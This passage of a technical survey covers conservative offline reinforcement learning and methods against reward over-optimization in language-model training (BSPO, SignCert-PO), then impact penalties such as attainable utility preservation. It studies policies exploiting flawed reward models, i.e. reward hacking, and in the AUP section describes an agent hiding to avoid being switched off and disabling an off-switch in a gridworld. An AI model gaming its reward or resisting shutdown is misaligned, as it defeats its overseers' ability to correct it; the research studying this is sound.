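CQL lowers D's estimated value because D is rare in the data, so it would do so even if the recorded reward for D really were 10 and the harm went unmeasured. But if the people or programs that produced the data had often chosen D, CQL would treat it as well supported and could even raise its value. CQL would also lower the estimate for a rare action that really was worth 10. BSPO applies the same idea to language models, where the unsupported actions are pieces of text.

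### Learning values from recorded actions only

CQL's critic still estimates values for unseen actions and then corrects them. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed the need for those estimates. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) trains V and Q together, using only actions in the data:

L_V = E_data[ w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ], where w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ otherwise

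L_Q = E_data[ (r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a))² ]

The first line is an expectile loss. At τ = 0.5, it makes V the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high, so V rises toward the highest value among the recorded actions. V approaches that value as τ approaches 1.

If the data contain A, B and C in their usual proportions but never D, V is 1.69 at τ = 0.5, 2.48 at τ = 0.9 and 2.93 at τ = 0.99. The critic's estimate of 10 for D has no effect, because D appears in neither loss.

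The protection is weaker once D appears in the data. If D makes up 1% of the records and the critic still overvalues it at 10, V is 2.74 at τ = 0.9 but 5.84 at τ = 0.99. A higher τ moves V closer to the value of the best action but gives more weight to outliers. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for maze tasks and 0.7 for robot locomotion.

IQL needs separate networks for V and Q because a high return can come from luck. A single network that applied the expectile loss to r + γQ(s′, a′) would favour actions that had once happened to lead somewhere good. In IQL, V is weighted toward the value of the best actions, while Q averages over the random outcomes of each action. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still uses IQL's value estimates to train a newer kind of policy network.

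### Tying the policy to the data

IQL's losses produce values but no policy. To get one, Kostrikov and colleagues used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the data while giving more weight to better actions. It maximises

E_data[ exp(A(s, a)/β) · log π(a | s) ]

Levine and colleagues derive weighted imitation from the KL penalty. When the behaviour policy is the base, weighted imitation fits a network to the best policy under that penalty. An action missing from the data gets no weight, however high its estimated value.

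A rare action with an inflated estimate can get a very large weight. With β = 1 and the base policy's data, each record of D has a weight of about 3,750, so D makes up 1% of the records but 97% of the total weight. Kostrikov and colleagues capped the weights at 100, which would reduce D's share here to 44%.

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, is for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. The policy outputs a single action π(s), and training maximises

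λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and λ sets the weight of the value estimate. The best π(s) lies where the two terms balance, at a distance from a of λ/2 times the slope of Q. The imitation term therefore keeps the policy near the data when Q rises gently, but a steep enough error can still carry it a long way. Unlike AWR, TD3+BC can settle on an action that nobody recorded. As *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) explains, it restrains only the policy and leaves the critic's targets alone. A later method, ReBRAC, also penalises distance from the data in those targets, and uses larger networks and several other refinements.

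### When the estimates are too low

A penalty for departing from the data can hurt a policy even when the data are good. Suppose a behaviour policy chose at random among ten actions, so that each action has plenty of records and the critic's estimates should be reliable. A policy that always takes the best action still has a CQL divergence of 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. Levine and colleagues make the same objection to the KL penalty, which would keep the policy close to random in a setting where unrestrained methods work well. They prefer to rule out actions that lack support in the data and let the policy concentrate on any of the rest.

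*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the share of random data grew. It proposes a milder penalty whose baseline for each state is the smaller of the policy's divergence from the data and a fixed tolerance. The paper proves that the resulting value is still a lower bound.

Low estimates cause another problem if the agent later learns online. Suppose the policy takes C, worth 3, but CQL has pushed its estimate down to −2. The agent tries A while exploring and receives 1. A now appears better than C, so the policy switches to A, even though it is worse. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed this pattern in a simulated robot picking up objects. CQL's success rate dropped when online training began and recovered only as the estimates rose to the scale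 of real returns.

Their method, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), stops lowering an estimate once it reaches the value of a reference policy, V_ref(s). In practice this is the behaviour policy, whose value they can take from the recorded returns. The change to CQL is a single line that replaces the first average with

E_π[ max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s)) ]

When Q(s, a) is below V_ref(s), the maximum no longer depends on Q, so Q is no longer pushed down. In the example, the base policy's value of 1.62 would be the floor for C, so A's reward of 1 would no longer look like an improvement, but B's reward of 2 still would. The floor therefore guards against the policy becoming worse than the behaviour policy, but not against every decline.

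Nakamoto and colleagues tested eleven tasks, scoring each out of 100 before and after online training. The average rose from 44 to 90 with Cal-QL, from 42 to 71 with CQL and from 50 to 69 with IQL. Removing the penalty when online training began lowered the average from 42 to 29, so the agent still needed some conservatism at that stage. Cal-QL helped most with narrow data, where CQL's estimates were furthest below the real returns. With varied data, the two methods behaved similarly.

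### How the methods rank

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL, a collection of simulated robot tasks in which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In the first published results, from 2020, CQL scored 110.5 on a hopping task with a mix of random and expert data, while the best competing method scored 11.1. In a medium-sized maze, it scored 61.2 and every other method scored 0. CQL also did well on Atari games when data were scarce. With 1% of another agent's recorded play, it scored 14,012 points on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the next best method. With 10% of the records, it fell behind on two of the five games.

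Kostrikov and colleagues compared the main methods a year later. The last column below shows the average of more recent runs of the same locomotion tasks, which *UNIQ* (2026) takes from a public code library.

| Method | Locomotion, 2021 | Mazes, 2021 | Locomotion, later runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 51.9 | 16.7 | 50.4 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 | 76.4 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 | 78.3 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 | 81.6 |
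| ReBRAC | – | – | 89.7 |

The locomotion tasks are a weak test because imitating only the best tenth of the recorded episodes scored 74.0 on them in 2021, nearly as much as the methods that learned values. The larger mazes are more informative because few or none of their recorded episodes show a good route from start to finish, so the agent has to join pieces of different episodes. Joining them requires value estimates that carry information back from the goal, and the same imitation method scored only 22.4 across the maze tasks.

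Rankings also depend on tuning. ReBRAC scores 102.3 on one hopping dataset in *UNIQ* and 60.6 on the same task in *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its best published penalty strengths, listed in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), vary tenfold among datasets for the same robot. Finding the best setting by running the policy in the real environment means that training is no longer fully offline.

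Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a comparison around this problem. They gave each of ten methods a fixed range of settings for all nine datasets, trained 20 policies per method on each dataset, and simulated an engineer choosing among eight of them using a limited number of test episodes. No method was consistently good. ReBRAC ranked first at some number of test episodes on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their unified algorithm because they judged its performance too poor to justify its complexity.

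The simulated engineer was also subject to a form of the optimizer's curse. Some ReBRAC policies had lower average returns than others but higher returns in their best episodes, so a few extra tests could lead the engineer to choose a worse policy.

CQL does better in some other comparisons. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared methods at their default settings for agents that must adapt to new tasks. IQL was the most robust, CQL generally matched it and was clearly ahead in two environments, and TD3+BC was usually behind both. But when the agent has to learn from images, plain imitation generally beats CQL, according to *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). IQL and a tuned ReBRAC are the better-supported choices today, and CQL's large early leads were due more to the weakness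 of competing methods in 2020 than to its own strength.

### Whether the values or the policy step limits performance

Much of this work has tried to improve the critic. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested whether that was the right priority, using 15,488 training runs in eight environments. They trained each critic first and then derived policies from it in different ways, including AWR and an objective like TD3+BC's that adds an imitation term to the value estimate. The TD3+BC-style objective matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings.

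On a walking robot with varied, low-quality data, AWR scored 99 with IQL's critic and 94 with a simpler critic that only estimated the behaviour policy's values. Switching to a TD3+BC-style objective roughly doubled these scores, to 191 and 193, so the choice of critic made little difference. The large maze was an exception because doing well there depends on good value estimates over long distances.

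Park and colleagues give several reasons for AWR's weakness. It can't move beyond the range of the recorded actions, even where the critic correctly assigns higher values to actions outside it. A few records with very large weights can also dominate training, so the policy overfits them. Avoiding unseen actions therefore hurts AWR's performance, most of all when the data are varied and the critic is good.

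Jackson and colleagues' results support the emphasis on the policy step. They replaced ReBRAC's plain imitation term with AWR's weighted one, so that the policy was trained directly on the critic's estimates and imitated mainly the better actions in the data. This combination beat ReBRAC at every testing budget on six of the nine datasets and lost to it at every budget on one. It beat IQL at every budget on seven.

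Even a good policy step doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar states. Park and colleagues let offline-trained policies continue learning online and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many environments, the error stayed flat on states like those in the data but fell on states the agent itself reached. Only the error on states the agent reached tracked performance closely. The methods in this section restrain unfamiliar actions in familiar states, and current ones may already do that about as well as the data allow. Levine and colleagues cite a theoretical reason unfamiliar states matter so much. If an imitator errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, its total errors over H steps can grow with H²ε, because one error can lead to states where it makes more. If it can also collect correct examples in the states it reaches, the total grows only with Hε.

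*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) used two conservative critics, CQL and IQL, to steer a frozen policy. Neither consistently did better than methods that kept actions close to the frozen policy's own. CQL's critic improved on the frozen policy in 4 of 12 tests and IQL's in 5, but IQL's guidance made a hopping robot fail almost completely in three other tests.

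## Keeping language models where the reward model is reliable

A language model trained with a reward model faces much the same problem as an offline agent. The reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons, so its score for an answer unlike anything in that set is an extrapolation, and sampling more answers won't correct it. Dai, Chen and colleagues adapted the offline approach to text in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), gives the lowest possible value to any token outside the distribution of the reward model's training data and leaves other values unchanged.

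### Where the reward model fails

The behaviour policy here, p(a | s), is the probability that token a follows text s in the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues call a token "supported" if this probability is above zero, and an answer "supported" if all its tokens are.

Dai and colleagues tested whether this distinction predicts the reward model's mistakes. As is usual in this research, they used a larger "gold" reward model instead of human judges, both to label the comparisons that trained a smaller proxy reward model and later to evaluate the policy. They collected every answer from an ordinary PPO run and paired each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of the pairs with supported answers and 58.10% of those with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was smaller in two repeat runs, at 71.56%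 against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%.

Some of the gap could come from answer length or general drift rather than support, because unsupported answers became more common as training went on and a long answer has more chances to include an unsupported token. The proxy also got about a quarter of the supported pairs wrong, and BSPO does not address those errors.

### The modified Bellman update

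BSPO keeps the ordinary Bellman target for supported tokens only:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], if p(a | s) > 0

Q(s, a) ← Q_min, otherwise

Q_min is r_min/(1 − γ), the return from receiving the lowest possible reward at every step forever, so no action can have a lower return. Unlike CQL's graduated penalty, this one has a sharp cutoff, so a supported token receives no penalty however rare it is.

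Dai and colleagues prove that repeating this update makes the estimates converge to a single set of values. After one update, any two sets of estimates have the same value for every unsupported token, and each update shrinks the largest remaining difference between them to at most γ times its previous size.

In the final values, every unsupported token is worth Q_min, and every supported token is worth between Q_min and its ordinary value. A supported token loses value only if the policy might choose an unsupported one later. Suppose that after a supported token, the policy chooses equally often between a supported ending worth 4 and an unsupported ending that the reward model scores at 10. Without discounting, the token's ordinary value is 7. If Q_min is −15, BSPO values the token at −5.5. Once the policy stops choosing the unsupported ending, both calculations give 4.

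A policy that always takes the action with the highest BSPO value uses only supported tokens. For such a policy, the BSPO values of supported tokens equal their ordinary values, so the standard proof of policy improvement still applies when actions are limited to those tokens. Each new policy therefore earns more than the last until training reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

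"Best" here means best according to the reward model, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the true reward. It also assumes exact values and a policy update that switches entirely to the highest-valued action, whereas PPO uses a learned critic and changes the policy in small steps.

### From theory to a working trainer

A critic that learned Q would need an output for every token in the vocabulary. Dai and colleagues train a state-value critic instead, which needs only one output for each text. This loses nothing, because adding a token to a text always leads to the same new text. If the last token was unsupported, the new text's value becomes

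V(s′) ← (Q_min − r(s, a)) / γ

Putting this into Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) gives Q_min again.

The behaviour policy comes from the reward model. Developers usually turn a language model into a reward model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues keep the next-token layer and add the score layer alongside it. They train the network on the usual comparison loss plus 0.01 times the next-token prediction loss on the same data. The resulting model, ScoreLM, predicts preferences about as accurately as a standard reward model and needs almost no extra compute to run.

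A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a threshold has to define which tokens count as unsupported. In the main experiments, a token is unsupported when its predicted probability is 0.0001 or less, and the text that ends in it gets a target value of −15. Thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked. Progress was slower at 0.001, which probably excludes legitimate tokens, and at 0.0000001, which probably includes unfamiliar ones. Target values from −10 to −25 produced similar training curves when the lowest reward was −10.

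The penalty's effect on the policy depends on how PPO computes advantages. Under generalized advantage estimation, the value of the text just after a token enters that token's advantage with a weight of only γ(1 − λ), because the next step's temporal-difference error subtracts most of it. With no discounting and λ = 0.95, lowering that value by 17, from 2 to −15, reduces the token's advantage by only 0.85. At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, and BSPO would on average favour the same tokens as ordinary PPO. Like GAA, BSPO works only to the extent that training uses the critic's intermediate predictions.

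### The four actions again

Suppose the reward model's training data contain A, B and C but not D, and the lowest possible value is −15. D's estimated value then changes from 10 to −15, and the estimated value of the state changes from 1.77 to 1.52. D's advantage becomes −16.52, while C has the highest advantage, 1.48. By the end of training, the policy chooses only C, whose true value is 3. PAR and CQL barely improved on the base policy in this example because they limited the probability of C as well as D.

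The result depends on D being absent from the data. If the base policy had supplied the data, D would make up 1% of it, a hundred times the threshold. BSPO would then leave D's estimate at 10, and the policy would eventually choose D every time. CQL would still lower the estimate.

### Ensembles and other baselines

Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with five alternatives: PPO with no penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, constrained PPO, and two methods that use an ensemble of four reward models. Constrained PPO uses trial runs to find the proxy reward at which the gold reward starts to fall, then holds later runs near that point.

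The ensemble methods treat disagreement between reward models as a sign of error. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of the scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses

average score − c · variance of the scores

where c is the penalty strength. If three models scored D at 10, 2 and −5, the worst case would be −5 and the policy would avoid D. If they scored it at 9, 10 and 11, the worst case would be 9, still far above C's 3.

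The second case is a serious possibility because the members of these ensembles were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles still reward a misleading feature when all their members rely on it. Ensembles therefore help with errors that vary between training runs, but not with errors that come from the data.

### How well BSPO worked

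The main experiments used Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, as the policy. The gold model, based on Llama3-8B, was trained on 57,000 comparisons and relabelled 30,000 to train the proxies. The proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With each proxy, BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and finished higher than any other method's. Most of the other methods raised the proxy reward, but their gold reward eventually fell. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing, so a fixed proxy reward did not reliably indicate when to stop training.

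The number of unsupported tokens rose sharply in the other runs when the gold reward began to fall but stayed low under BSPO, which supports the proposed explanation. Answers from ordinary PPO and the uncertainty-weighted ensemble also drifted toward the maximum length, while BSPO's answers stayed moderate in length even though it has no rule about length.

BSPO kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to deteriorate. This is the clearest advantage of measuring support directly. Distance from the starting model is a poor guide to where the reward model is accurate, so a KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy out of regions where the reward model is inaccurate also keeps it out of some regions where it is accurate. The published BSPO algorithm includes a KL term, so the two methods can be combined.

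In a test closer to ordinary use, a 7-billion-parameter reward model learned from the dataset's original labels, and GPT-4o judged the policies' answers. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The ensemble prevented most of PPO's decline but gained little. Of the three, only BSPO was still improving. In a separate comparison, direct preference optimization (DPO) beat ordinary PPO 62% of the time but beat BSPO only 26% of the time. Every method did worse when 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong, but BSPO kept its lead.

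### What support leaves out

All of these judges, including GPT-4o, are models. Dai and colleagues note that a gold model is more consistent than people are, so it may be easier for a proxy to imitate. Using GPT-4o as a judge only partly addresses this problem.

Unfamiliar prompts are another difficulty because, for some of them, the reward model may not support any answer. If its next-token prediction were spread evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token would have a probability of about 0.00003. Every token would then fall below the threshold, and BSPO would provide no basis for choosing among them.

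BSPO also checks support one token at a time, so it can miss text that is strange as a whole but whose tokens are each predictable from the ones before. For example, after a phrase has appeared several times, a language model tends to predict it again with high probability, so repeated text may pass every check. Support also gives no protection where the training data are plentiful but misleading, such as when the judges favoured confident mistakes.

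### Finding advantages with fragile signs

BSPO needs a critic and the reward model's training data, but trainers who use group averages and someone else's reward model have neither. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues designed Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO) for this case in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It tests how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage, which would reverse the update.

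SignCert-PO builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A typical reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers h, its features, and computes the reward as w · h + b, where w and b belong to the last layer. Write h̄ for the group's average features. The constant b cancels, and answer j's advantage is

A_j = w · (h_j − h̄)

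If w changes by a small vector δ, the advantage changes by δ · (h_j − h̄). Among all changes of length ε, the most damaging one points straight along h_j − h̄ and shifts the advantage by ε · d_j, where d_j is the distance between h_j and h̄. The sign can therefore flip only when ε reaches

Δ_j = |A_j| / d_j

This is the certified radius. An answer has a small radius if its reward is close to the group's average reward or its features are far from the group's average features.

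SignCert-PO then replaces each advantage with its worst case within a tolerance of ε. A positive advantage becomes A_j − ε · d_j and a negative one becomes A_j + ε · d_j. Both equal the original advantage multiplied by the weight

1 − ε/Δ_j

With a tolerance of 0.1, an advantage of 0.5 changes as follows:

| Feature distance | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
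| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row the weight reverses the update, so training makes an answer less likely even though its reward was above average.

Each answer gets its own worst-case change to w, which is more pessimistic than assuming a single change for the whole group. Ono and colleagues show that the simpler alternatives fail. Group advantages sum to zero whatever w is, so minimising their sum has no effect. Minimising the average reward instead applies the same correction to reliable and unreliable answers.

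The calculation uses only features that the reward model has already computed, and training took about as long as with Dr.GRPO. Allowing every parameter of the reward model to change would be more thorough, but it requires a separate gradient for each answer, which used too much memory. The last-layer radius is never smaller than a first-order estimate of the radius for all parameters, so it can overstate how robust an answer is. It still ranked answers fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the radius and how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to the whole reward model.

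### Reversing updates on purpose

Ono and colleagues set the tolerance for each batch so that a chosen share of the answers have a radius below the tolerance. They tried shares from 10% to 50%. At 40%, training reverses the update for 40% of the answers in every batch, whether the reward model is good or bad.

Many of these answers are close to average. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a distance of 2, an advantage of 0.01 becomes −0.19, while an advantage of 0.39 becomes 0.19. Training therefore discourages an answer barely above average as strongly as it encourages a clearly good one. The rule also reverses the sign for unusual answers that scored slightly below average, which makes them more likely. A comparison with a version that set negative weights to zero would show whether the reversals themselves help.

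The four actions illustrate what reversal can achieve if we treat them as a group of four answers, with feature distances of 1 for A, B and C and 2.5 for D.

| Answer | Advantage | True advantage | Radius | New advantage, ε = 1 | New advantage, ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0.75 | 3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| B | −2 | 1.75 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 | 2.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | 6 | −5.25 | 2.4 | 3.5 | −0.25 |

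D's inflated reward raises the group average so much that all four advantages have the wrong sign. With a tolerance of 2.5, SignCert-PO corrects three of them and favours C most. With a tolerance of 1, it still favours D. If D's features had been as close to the average as the others', its radius would have been 6, and no tolerance could have reversed D's advantage without reversing the others first. SignCert-PO therefore catches a loophole only if the reward model's features for it are unusual relative to the reward it receives.

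In the experiments, an answer's closeness to the average mattered more than how unusual its features were. The answers with the lowest weights had much smaller advantages than the rest but only slightly different feature distances. A simplified version that ignored distance won 54.3% of comparisons, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for Dr.GRPO. About 85% of the improvement over Dr.GRPO therefore came from giving less weight to answers with small advantages.

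### SignCert-PO's results

Ono and colleagues used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The policies were small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, each with a proxy reward model of the same size. The comparison included Dr.GRPO, BSPO, an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of three models, and AdvPO. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* introduced AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from a single reward model's last-layer features but needs that model's training data. The table shows the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to a reference answer.

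| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
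| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO has the highest figure in five of the six rows, but with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, its lead over the next best method is within the variation between runs on both tasks. With Pythia 1B, the ensemble left the policy worse than before training. The ensemble's members were smaller than the other methods' reward models, but using full-sized members didn't help.

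The large gain with Pythia 1B came mainly from preventing a late collapse. Dr.GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. Stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak would have closed most of the gap, but finding the peak requires a trustworthy judge. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a penalty strength of 0.001, a tenth of the usual setting for this model, the gold reward collapsed under both methods.

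Retraining the reward model helped almost as much as SignCert-PO. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. Adding this method to Dr.GRPO raised the win rate with Pythia 1B to 57.6%, and combining it with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. Each figure comes from a single run.

The benefit of SignCert-PO depends on the quality of the reward model. With ten comparisons per prompt instead of one, SignCert-PO reached 77.9% with Pythia 1B, against 55.3% for Dr.GRPO. With twenty, the reward model had overfitted, and SignCert-PO did worse than Dr.GRPO at all six settings. Its best result was 56.1%, against 64.1% for Dr.GRPO. In those same runs, though, the reward model agreed with the gold model more often under SignCert-PO, so keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate doesn't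 guarantee that the policy learns more.

With the original data, stricter settings showed the same trade-off. Raising the share of reversed answers from 40% to 50% improved the reward model's average accuracy from 62.8% to 64.6%, but lowered the policy's win rate from 60.0% to 53.4%. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, every setting did worse than Dr.GRPO on summaries, some slightly and some by a lot.

### BSPO against SignCert-PO

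BSPO beat SignCert-PO in one of the six comparisons, by 78.3% to 66.0%, and lost the other five by between 7 and 28 percentage points. On instructions, it left both policies worse than before training, whereas in Dai and colleagues' earlier experiments on AlpacaFarm prompts, its gold reward rose throughout. The results for DPO also differed. It lost heavily to BSPO in the earlier work but beat it by 49.2% to 40.4% on summaries with Pythia 1B.

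Differences in implementation may account for some of this. Ono and colleagues found no public code for BSPO and wrote their own version, and four of the six BSPO results come from single runs. They tried three thresholds for BSPO and six settings for SignCert-PO, and chose the best for each using the gold model's ratings on the evaluation prompts, which gave SignCert-PO more chances to benefit from luck. The policies were also smaller than Alpaca-7B, and their summaries were at most 63 tokens long.

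The ranking of the methods doesn't depend on the choice of judge, at least for Pythia 1B. When Gemma-3-27B, a model unrelated to the others, judged the same policies, SignCert-PO won 43.7% of comparisons with the reference summaries, AdvPO 25.1% and BSPO 21.9%. The win rates themselves are much less stable, and SignCert-PO's was 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge.

One published sample answer fits the concern about repetition. When asked for seven famous places in Colorado, the BSPO policy kept repeating "Denver, Colorado", and its answer got the lowest gold score among those from the five trained policies. Each repetition is easy to predict from the text before it. SignCert-PO compares whole answers, so it can detect this kind of failure if the repetitive answer's features differ enough from those of the other answers in the group. That difference disappears if the whole group has become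 repetitive.

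## Penalising changes in what else the agent could achieve

BSPO and SignCert-PO are meant to keep a policy where the reward model is accurate. They aren't designed for the case where action D in the four-action example really yields a reward of 10 but causes damage that the reward doesn't measure. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is designed to reduce such damage, called side effects. It learns how well the agent could pursue other goals, called auxiliary goals, and penalises each action for changing those abilities compared with doing nothing.

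*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the method. The paper gives the example of a factory robot whose designers correct its reward function whenever they notice a mistake. A correction works well if the robot has only gone to the wrong place, but comes too late if it has broken expensive equipment. The equipment could have served many purposes, so breaking it reduces the robot's ability to pursue many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

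### The penalty

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns an action value Qᵢ for each. Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then pursuing goal i as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the reward used in training is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

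where λ is the penalty strength. Each difference in the penalty resembles an advantage, but the comparison is with doing nothing instead of with the policy's average, and the goal is one the agent isn't pursuing.

The penalty is divided by the scale because the units of reward are arbitrary. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both, so their ratio stays the same. This version of the scale requires positive auxiliary rewards. If they are not all positive, the designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

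For example, suppose a robot has to clear a crate from a doorway. It can push the crate to one side, where the crate can still be pushed back, or into a corner, where the crate will be stuck permanently. Using the corner is slightly quicker, so the reward is 1.2 instead of 1. Each of three auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the crate in a particular place. With γ = 0.9, having the crate in the right place from now on has a value of 10, and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9.

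| Action | Value of "crate in doorway" | Value of "crate to one side" | Value of "crate in corner" | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Push to one side | 9 | 10 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Push into corner | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The scale is 28, so the penalty is 10% of λ for the reversible push and 71% of λ for the irreversible one. With λ = 0.67, their rewards after the penalty are 0.93 and 0.72, so the robot pushes the crate to one side. It would push the crate into the corner if λ were below about 0.33, and would do nothing if λ were above about 9.7.

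A longer horizon sharpens the contrast. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for the reversible push is only 1% of λ, while the penalty for the irreversible one is still 67%. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a general version of this. If the agent can reliably get from each of two states to the other within k steps, the best achievable returns from the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any goal with a reward between 0 and 1 per step. When k is 1, this limit is 1, however long the horizon.

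In the four-action example, suppose that doing nothing earns 0, that D lowers the auxiliary values by 80%, and that the other actions lower them by 5%. C then beats D when λ is above 9.3 and beats doing nothing when λ is below 60. AUP's penalty doesn't depend on how rare D is, so AUP would penalise D even if it were common in the training data, whereas CQL and BSPO would not. But if D's high score came from a flaw in the reward model and D changed nothing else in the world, AUP would not penalise it.

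### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming better able to achieve things, as well as less able, because people must also be able to switch it off and correct it. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off, and it could prevent this by hiding. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal, so hiding raises every auxiliary value relative to doing nothing. A penalty only on decreases in these values would therefore not apply to hiding.

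Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that penalising gains as well as losses can hinder the agent from making desirable changes more than penalising losses alone would.

### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, had developed a closely related measure of impact, which AUP generalises. Instead of asking how well the agent could pursue various goals, relative reachability asks which states it could still get to. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks by a discount factor for each step it would need. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

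average over s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

Averaging over all states makes the penalty grow with the damage. If the penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, breaking one vase would make return impossible, and breaking ninety-nine more would add nothing to the penalty. But averaging requires a value for every pair of states, which is impractical outside very small worlds. AUP needs only one set of action values for each auxiliary goal.

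Both methods need a baseline to compare with, and a poor choice creates new problems:

| Baseline | What it compares the present with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were at the start | The agent takes sushi away from a diner, because eating it is irreversible |
| Inaction | How things would be if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward, then puts it back to break |
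| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The comparison misses delayed effects |

AUP uses stepwise inaction. Comparing outcomes only at the next step would miss delayed effects. For example, a vase placed on a conveyor belt is still intact at the next step but breaks later. The remedy is to simulate one future after the action and another after inaction, with the agent doing nothing more in either, and compare the two.

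Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in small gridworlds, tuning the penalty strength for each. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and AUP's measure both performed almost optimally in the sushi, vase and crate tests. They ran a separate off-switch test with only the other two baselines. There, with the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. The choice of baseline and whether the penalty counted gains therefore mattered more than whether it measured states or goals.

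### Random goals in gridworlds

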